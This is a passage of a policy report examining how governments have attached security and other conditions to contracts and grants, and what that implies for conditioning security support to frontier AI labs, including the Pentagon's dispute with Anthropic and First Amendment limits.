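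Federal cloud contracts reward companies that meet a security standard by letting them sell to government agencies, and a company can lose that right if its security slips. But the office that approves providers could not keep up with applications, and some agencies bought unapproved services instead of waiting. Their purchases weakened the condition, because a provider that can sell without approval has less reason to seek it.

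A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, which only the government can grant. It loses the clearance if it fails to protect the information. This is probably the closest precedent for offering a lab classified warnings, but a company that does not depend on government contracts can decline the clearance and the rules that come with it.

Officials in most of these programs seldom use their harshest penalties. They usually give a company a plan with deadlines for fixing its problems and save punishment for serious or repeated failures. The same approach would suit security support, because withdrawing a lab's protection also puts the country at risk.

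### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to develop four ways to improve security at AI developers. Their ratings are informed judgments, since nobody has tried any of the first three on frontier labs.

| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, and a regulator inspects and fines them | High | High |
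| Authorization for federal use | Agencies buy AI only from developers that meet the standards | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies its members | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government helps with intelligence, test attacks and vetting, and developers choose their own practices | Low | Low |

Authorization for federal use is the option most like a condition on support. An office in the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, would set a lab's security tier based on how agencies planned to use its models and how sensitive the agencies' data was. The lowest tier would match RAND's SL1 to SL3, the middle tier SL4, and the top tier, for secret military and intelligence data, SL5. The lab would write a security plan and hire an accredited outside firm to test it. Approval might last two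 years, with regular scans and audits, and the office could suspend it.

The model gets only a medium rating for security because labs can stay out or apply only for the lowest tier. If the government sets a very high standard, it may drive labs away and lose access to their models. Compliance is also rated medium because the main incentive is federal business, which matters much more to some developers than to others. A loophole makes the problem worse, since agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services without the labs having to apply the full set of controls to the internal systems where they develop those models.

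The voluntary model would give labs most of the help that security support would offer, but without conditions. Mitch and colleagues do not rate a combined model in which labs get this help only if they meet the standards. It would presumably score near the federal-use model. Labs could still refuse, with the added risk of theft worked out in the earlier four-lab example, but the offer might also attract a lab with little interest in federal sales.

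### Defense contractors and self-assessment

Cybersecurity rules for defense contractors are about as closely tied to the purpose of the money as a condition can be. The Pentagon gives companies sensitive information so that they can build weapons, and their contracts require them to protect it. The usual standard for sensitive but unclassified information contains 110 requirements. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance.

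Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to the defense industry association NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. Officials selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), but they could evaluate contracts for only nine of them.

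The auditors found that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, and some handled known software flaws poorly. MeriTalk describes another audit, of ten universities and companies doing military research. Four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and three were slow to deal with vulnerabilities.

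These samples are too small to show how common the failures were across the industry. The clause may have led some contractors to improve, but the samples can't show how they would have behaved without it. Still, some companies that had agreed to the clause lacked basic protections, which are far less than a lab would need against a foreign intelligence service.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announced in early 2020. Private assessors approved by the department would check contractors, and a company without the right certificate could not win the contract. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) provided a contract clause in which officials specify the CMMC level a company must reach. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second phase, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would make outside assessment a common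 requirement.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon (also called the Department of War) suspended the second phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to compliance costs that it says were forcing innovative companies out of defense work. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800.

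There were also too few assessors to meet the deadline, as the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, acknowledged in Lopez (2026), *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The trade association ACRA reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and only about 100 accredited assessors were available, or about 1,000 companies for each assessor. Even if companies needed a new assessment only every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 333 a year, more than one every working day.

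Contractors must still protect this kind of sensitive information. Under the rules on the Department of War's program page, those that hold it assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and confirm each year that they still comply. The government also conducts some assessments itself. The Pentagon is therefore again relying mainly on self-assessment, at least for now, although that method had failed its audits.

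Opinions differ on whether the pause was sensible. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already been tried and had failed. The audits support that claim. But more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments backed the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies also wants less reliance on assessments that capture a single moment, which is a fair criticism of any certificate that lasts three years. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

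This history is good evidence against trusting companies to assess themselves, but much weaker evidence that outside assessment works, because the Pentagon suspended that requirement before most contractors had to meet it.

### Chip factories and childcare

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department more than $50 billion, including $39 billion in incentives to make semiconductors in the United States. The conditions on the money ranged from national security to the daily lives of factory workers, a mix similar to that in Biden's order on federal land.

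The main security term bars a company that takes a grant from substantially expanding its chip production in China or certain other countries for ten years, and the government can recover the whole grant from a company that breaks this rule. The term serves the purpose of the grants by keeping public money from helping companies grow in countries whose chip industries worried Congress.

It is hard to tell how much the rule changed companies' behavior, because a company with no plans to expand in China could comply without changing any decisions. To measure the effect, officials would need to know each company's plans before it applied for support.

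Childcare was less closely related to the program's purpose. In February 2023 the department announced that any applicant seeking more than $150 million in direct funding must submit a plan for providing its workers with childcare (Barr, 2023, *Commerce Department requiring proposal for child care as part of CHIPS funding*). The administration argued in the White House's *Experts Agree CHIPS Manufacturing and National Security Bolstered by Childcare* (2023) that this served national security as well as families, because the new factories would need more workers. The connection is plausible, though factories can make chips without providing childcare, and the country could pay for childcare in other ways.

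By May 2024 the government had announced seven grant winners, five of which were receiving more than $150 million, according to The 19th (2024). At least one company had done more than write a plan. Micron, due to receive $6.1 billion, had started building a child care center for 124 children across from its Idaho headquarters and the site of its new factory, and it planned another in New York. But construction in Idaho began before the White House announced the grant. Micron may have wanted the center anyway, or it may have started early because it knew Commerce would ask for one.

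Critics complained that childcare and other social terms slowed the program down. The timing gives them some support, since the government took more than a year after announcing the application terms to name those seven winners. But it was also negotiating awards worth billions of dollars and had environmental reviews to consider. No similar group of applicants was exempt from the social terms, so there is no comparison to show how much delay they caused. Comparing awards above and below the $150 million threshold doesn't help much, because larger awards would probably take longer to negotiate anyway.

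In July 2023 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory, saying that it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. TSMC had not yet won a grant, and the childcare term did not cause this well-known delay. The delay supports the administration's concern about labor, although childcare would not have supplied the specialists TSMC lacked. The claim that the childcare term caused serious delay remains unproven.

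The government can also release a large recipient from terms it has already accepted. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for largely with grant money it had promised but not yet handed over. Intel announced that the deal would end the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received.

### Hospitals and electronic records

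Payments for electronic health records provide better evidence that conditions can change what organizations do. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors money to replace paper records, and payments began in 2011. To qualify, a hospital had to make "meaningful use" of a certified system, which meant carrying out listed tasks such as entering prescriptions electronically, and review its security risks. From 2015, hospitals that had not complied faced cuts in their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people.

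In federal surveys, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from about 9 percent in 2008 to about 84 percent in 2015. Some of that growth would have happened without the public money, as software improved and became cheaper.

To separate the two, the health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. After payments began, annual growth in the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones.

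The eligible group therefore sped up by 11 points a year and the other group by about 3, so the program's apparent effect was roughly 8 points a year. This is an estimate of additionality, and no similar estimate exists for the chip grants or the defense rules. The comparison is imperfect because psychiatric hospitals differ from general ones in ways that may affect how soon they buy software. But the gap is large, and hospitals had to use the systems as well as install them.

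The gains were smaller where the program required less. Congress also wanted hospitals to exchange records so that doctors could see a patient's care elsewhere. A. Jay Holmgren, Vaishali Patel and Adler-Milstein found that in 2015 only 29.7 percent of hospitals could find, send, receive and integrate patient information, and only 18.7 percent often used information from outside in treating patients. Sharing depends on other hospitals and on software companies, and a hospital may not want to make it easier for patients to switch to a competitor. The early payment rules did little to overcome these obstacles.

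Hospitals changed their practice most in the areas measured for payment. A lab paid to reach SL4 might likewise install every control on the inspector's list and give less thought to attacks the list doesn't cover.

### A few very rich labs

Frontier labs are easier to check than defense contractors. There are only a handful of them, so the shortage of assessors that stopped CMMC need not recur. The $593,800 cost would hardly matter, since it is less than 0.01 percent of a $10 billion research budget. Mitch and colleagues also expect that the small number of developers would allow closer oversight, tailored to each one.

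Providing security support could also help the government check whether a lab is meeting its conditions. When an intelligence agency attacks a lab's network as a test, it learns whether the lab has kept its security promises, which the Pentagon can't learn from a contractor's self-assessment. Security support offers no similar check on safety conditions, because breaking into a network reveals little about how carefully a lab tests its models.

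Money will influence rich labs less than it influenced hospitals, many of which needed help buying expensive systems and could not easily give up Medicare income. The facility clearance is a more useful comparison because, like a classified warning, it comes only from the government. But defense companies accept the burdens of a clearance because it brings in paid work, which a warning about foreign hackers does not.

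The government's dependence on the labs is a greater worry. The Pentagon suspended outside assessment because it feared losing suppliers, even though it had tens of thousands of them. Federal agencies used unapproved cloud services because they did not want to wait for approval. If only three or four companies could build the models the military and intelligence agencies rely on, officials would find it very hard to exclude one for breaking its terms, and the lab would know this.

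A government could prepare for this by agreeing in advance on smaller penalties, which officials would be more likely to impose because they would still have a supplier. For its model of enforced standards, the RAND team suggests giving a lab 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, then imposing fines that grow if the lab does nothing. A support contract could set the same deadlines, after which the government would raise the lab's rent or reclaim a grant.

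Whether companies met a condition seems to have depended more on how easily outsiders could check it than on how closely it related to the purpose of the money. Contractors neglected passwords, which were central to their duty, while Micron built a nursery that anyone could visit. A few cases cannot establish a rule, and Micron may have built the nursery anyway. Still, these cases add support for starting with safety conditions that officials can check without judging alignment.

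## Would safety conditions politicize AI safety, and could the law prevent it?

Even a condition that officials can easily check is open to abuse. An administration might enforce it only against labs it dislikes, or rewrite it to suit its own politics. People often call both politicization, but that word covers several problems that each need a different remedy.

| Kind of politicization | What happens | How to test for it |
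|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The terms change when another party takes power | Did the terms change without new evidence about AI's risks? |
| Selective enforcement | Officials punish one lab for conduct they accept from others | Would a lab on better terms with the government have got the same treatment? |
| Redefinition | "Safety" or "security" comes to mean the views or uses that a government prefers | Could a lab with safe, well-guarded models still fail? |

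Trump's revocation of Biden's order on federal land is the clearest case of a new president undoing the last one's policy. But elections are supposed to change policy, and support for safety measures has not split entirely along party lines. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how AI could help hackers, the Trump administration began asking labs for testing and outside audits.

### The order against "woke AI"

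On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

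The order cites some real faults, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Any buyer could reasonably object to that. But the only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls an "existential threat to reliable AI." The order defines this ideology to include the distortion of facts about race and sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company could reasonably wonder whether a model that accurately summarized research on unconscious bias would pass. Democrats in Congress's AI caucus replied that the administration's "fixation on 'anti-woke inputs' is definitionally not neutral," according to the National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025).

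In practice, the order requires less than its language suggests. Companies can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Agencies may make exceptions for national security systems. A company that breaks its contract gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, and if the agency then ends the contract, the company pays the cost of removing the model. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance also relied mainly on paperwork. The office told agencies to obtain usage policies, basic documentation about each model, and a way for users to report answers that broke the principles.

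The order is therefore a case of redefinition, though a much milder one in practice than in its wording. It also covers only models that the government buys, and says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. But security support protects a whole company, so the same two principles in a support agreement could apply to products the government never uses.

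Truth-seeking also sounds much like honesty, which alignment research tries to instill in models. A safety condition requiring "honest" models could therefore become political even if its wording stayed the same. One administration might fail a model for what it said about race, and the next for what it said about climate change.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The order on woke AI did not lead to a public fight with a frontier lab comparable to the one over military use that began in early 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts.

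American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

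That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk," or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

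Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon then made the label official under two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge the label under each law in a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the appeals court's decision.

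| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and the label under the 2010 law | The label under the 2018 law |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as it should |
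| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic had a right to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, two judges to one |

The courts reviewed different actions under different definitions, so both could be right about the labels. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower 2010 law. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile.

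Judge Lin found the security explanation hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before his department called it a danger. The day after the formal decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He had written in the memo behind that decision that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government also gave up its early claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, since the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

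The appeals court majority thought this last point mattered less because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon by objecting to a supplier of critical military software keeping control over its lawful uses. Soldiers need to know that their tools will work. But this is mainly an argument for buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon could do and Anthropic had offered to make easier. It does little to justify telling defense contractors to stop doing unrelated business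 with Anthropic.

There is little sign that a change of administration caused the dispute, because the same administration had accepted the limits for much of 2025. The courts disagree about whether enforcement was selective. The punishment singled out Anthropic, although Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" language in all of the department's AI contracts.

The evidence of redefinition is stronger. A law against sabotage of military supplies was used to punish Anthropic for limits it had stated openly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic, though the three groups often disagree about technology policy.

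On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies.

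The episode also shows that a government can use its leverage to remove a company's safeguards as well as add them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use before refusing to drop the last two. The administration has also used money against state safety rules. Its 2025 AI Action Plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations," as the National Law Review noted. A government that controlled a lab's secure data center would have even more leverage over the lab's safeguards.

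### Research grants and university politics

Universities are a closer comparison than military contracts in one respect, because the government was giving them money rather than buying a product. In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard demands covering hiring, admissions, governance and an outside audit of "viewpoint diversity." It presented them largely as a response to antisemitism on campus. Harvard refused, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants.

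Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard that September. She held that the government had violated the university's freedom of speech and ignored the steps Congress requires before an agency cuts off funds over discrimination. She called the government's stated concern about antisemitism a "smokescreen." The government appealed in December 2025.

Columbia University negotiated after losing about $400 million in grants. In July 2025 it agreed to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and it got most of the grants back. That October the administration tried an offer instead of a threat, promising nine universities favorable treatment in federal funding if they signed a "compact" whose terms ranged from a tuition freeze to protection for conservative ideas. Most declined.

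These cases involve both selective enforcement and redefinition. Much of the frozen money paid for medical and scientific research unrelated to the complaints, which made it useful as leverage. A lab is best protected against similar treatment if it can do without government support. Most frontier labs could replace a grant, but a lab that had moved its best model into a government site would be more like Columbia. Harvard also waited about five months for its ruling, and a foreign intelligence service could steal a lab's model weights in much less time.

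### Would narrower terms avoid the problem?

Limiting the conditions to security would not remove the risk of politicization, because officials can misuse security terms too. The Pentagon punished Anthropic with a security label and did not need a safety condition to do it. Officials could use the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law against safety work. If training a model counts as manipulating it, and a refusal denies the user a function, an official might call a model a security risk because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The court did not go that far, and its ruling concerned a customer's own systems, but a support agreement that required labs to avoid "supply chain risk" without defining it would invite that argument. Officials could also misuse staff vetting, for example by screening out people for their politics.

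Leaving the terms unwritten would not help either. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public cannot judge the standards in the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models, or find out who helped shape it. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to prove. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an official may not pressure private companies into punishing a group for its advocacy, but a victim of such pressure needs evidence. Anthropic could point to two angry social media posts and a memo with complaints about its public statements. If officials had made the same threats by telephone and stopped sharing intelligence with the company, it would have had much less to show a judge.

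Public opinion gives some hope that safety conditions could outlast a change of government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. But people who share a worry may want different remedies, and the fight over "woke AI" shows how easily the parties disagree about what a model should say.

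Safety conditions would still add to the danger, because officials have more discretion in deciding whether a model is aligned than in checking whether a door was locked. The danger is much smaller for safety terms that officials can check without judging alignment.

### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to attach political conditions to its help. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it was free to withhold. The doctrine is hard to apply because every program has to define what it pays for. Two Supreme Court cases show how to distinguish such definitions from unconstitutional conditions.

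*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned federal grants for family planning. The health department's rules barred clinics from providing abortion counseling or referrals, or promoting abortion, within a funded project. Clinics could still do these things with other money if they kept that work physically and financially separate from the project. The court upheld the rules five to four, reasoning that the government was only deciding what its own program would pay for.

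*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned money for fighting AIDS abroad. Congress had barred groups from spending the money to promote prostitution, and nobody challenged that term in the Supreme Court. But the law also required most groups to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The court struck down this requirement by six votes to two because it controlled what a group said outside the program. A group cannot profess a belief while spending public money and then disown it in its other work.

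No court has applied these cases to security support for AI labs, so the ratings below are inferences.

| Condition | If it covers only the supported site or product | If it covers everything the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the site | Almost certainly lawful | Probably lawful |
| Publish a safety framework | Probably lawful | Uncertain, especially if the lab must state opinions |
| Train models to express certain values | Probably lawful for a model the government buys | Probably unlawful if courts treat a model's answers as the lab's speech |

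A duty to guard a funded data center fits *Rust* well, since the government is paying for a secure building and can insist on getting one. Locks, logs and background checks are also mostly conduct, not speech. The First Amendment would matter only in marginal cases, such as vetting rules that excluded employees who had criticized the president.

A duty to publish a safety framework compels speech. But courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, and describing one's own safety tests is very different from pledging to oppose prostitution. Requiring companies to state opinions is legally riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A lab might likewise object to declaring which AI risks it considers catastrophic.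 A government could reduce the problem by asking which tests the lab runs, what the results were and which safeguards it uses. It could also limit the duty to models that the lab trains or keeps at the supported site.

The hardest case is a duty to train models to express certain values. When the government buys a model, it can specify what it wants, as any customer can. Anthropic already made a separate version of Claude for national security agencies, because the ordinary commercial model can refuse government requests, as it did with some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. A lab that can build a separate version remains free to train its other models as it likes. A condition that dictated the values of every model would look much more like the pledge the court struck down in 2013.

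That conclusion depends on whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech, which is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Lin did not need to decide the question because she ruled on the government's reaction to Anthropic's public statements. She left the claim of viewpoint discrimination open.

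A safety condition need not concern opinions. Requiring a model to refuse help with nerve gas is closer to a product safety rule than to a political creed. It would probably be easier to defend than requiring the model to be "neutral" about contested questions, a term that would be challenged in court.

The doctrine protects only constitutional rights, so a condition that is merely foolish or partisan can survive if it regulates conduct alone. The government also has more freedom when it acts as a buyer, because courts then weigh a contractor's free speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. Judge Lin thought that Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond managing a contract, and that Anthropic would win even under this more lenient test.

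### Congress, agencies and broken promises

Even a condition that respects free speech is illegal if the official who imposed it had no power to do so. Congress decides what federal money is for and may attach terms to it. An agency may add terms only if a law allows it to. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department told cities they had to help with immigration enforcement to get certain police grants. Several federal appeals courts blocked this requirement because Congress had not authorized it, but one in New York upheld it.

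An agency also has to give honest reasons and consider the evidence. Judge Lin found the label under the 2010 law "arbitrary and capricious," partly because the government kept changing its explanation. These rules also apply to safety conditions. If the Energy Department offered labs space in a secure data center, a lab could ask a court whether the law funding the building allowed the department to demand alignment research in return. Congress could settle that question by addressing it clearly in the statute.

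When a lab breaks a valid condition, the government can stop paying, and it can recover past payments if the agreement allows it. Federal grant rules already let agencies withhold payments, disallow costs or end an award for noncompliance. Where the law and the award permit, agencies can also end a grant that no longer serves "agency priorities." The Trump administration used this language to cancel many research grants in 2025. A lab that accepted the same language in a support agreement could meet every safety term and still lose its funding after an election changed the agency's priorities.

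The False Claims Act is harsher. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or property, and it lets the government collect three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose a lab receives $100 million after certifying that outsiders test every new model, though its managers know this is false. If a court treated the whole grant as the loss, the lab could owe $300 million. It might owe far less if the money had paid for guards who did their jobs.

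The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about the missing tests and paid anyway, the lab would have a good defense. The act applies more readily to grants and subsidized sites than to threat warnings, because a lab that receives a warning usually hasn't claimed any money or property.

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against defense contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity, and an insider who brings a successful case can receive between 15 and 30 percent of the proceeds. That reward could help expose a lab that lied about its tests. But the law can also serve political ends. A January 2025 executive order told agencies to make contractors and grantees certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs and agree that the certificate mattered to payment. That May, the department announced an initiative to bring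 cases over false certificates. The threat of triple damages gives recipients reason to abandon lawful programs too, since they cannot be sure how a prosecutor will read the certificate. A vague safety certificate, such as one stating that a lab's models are "aligned," would expose labs to the same threat.

### Safeguards against abuse

Putting the terms in a statute is the best protection against turnover, but loose wording makes it much weaker. Anthropic won under a law that applied to an "adversary" and lost under one that applied to "any person," though Congress had passed both. A statute on security support should therefore define what counts as a breach and say what officials may not demand in return for help, including changes to a model's political views or to a lab's limits on how customers use its models. The Pentagon could still decline to buy a model with limits it disliked, but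 it could not threaten to leave that model unprotected. This proposal is an inference from the Pentagon dispute, and the military would probably resist it.

Published criteria make selective enforcement easier to spot, since rivals, reporters and judges can compare what the government demanded of each lab. The requirement to undergo a test attack or a weapons evaluation can be public even though some details must stay secret. Publication alone is a weak safeguard if the criteria are vague. The order on woke AI is public, for example, but a developer still cannot be sure which answers would violate it.

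An independent assessor would have been useful in the Pentagon dispute. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the only analysis behind the label was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. An outside engineer could have quickly told Hegseth that Anthropic had no way to remotely switch off an installed model. But a president can put pressure on an assessor whose job or budget depends on the administration. Fixed terms of office and multi-year funding would help, as would a rule that the assessor publishes its findings when officials overrule them.

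Under equal application, every lab that receives the same support accepts the same terms, and officials explain any exception in writing. This would stop a president from writing special terms for a company he disliked, but he could still choose a general term that he knew only one company would refuse. An assessor should therefore also ask whether a term serves the purpose of the support.

A right of appeal is most useful before the government acts. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had corrected any error by sending its evidence to Anthropic on March 19 and considering the company's reply. By then Trump and Hegseth had publicly condemned the company, and customers were looking for other suppliers. Judge Lin thought an earlier hearing could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of the technology.

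The law on discrimination that Burroughs applied in Harvard's case offers a better model. Before cutting off money, an agency must give notice, try to secure voluntary compliance, hold a hearing and make a formal finding. It must then report to Congress and wait 30 days, and it may cut off money only for the program where the discrimination occurred. A support agreement could copy most of these rules. It should also name the court that hears disputes, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2025 that many challenges to canceled grants belong in a specialized court that mainly awards money. Money would not help a lab whose weights were stolen during the dispute, so threat warnings and other basic protection should continue until any appeal is over.
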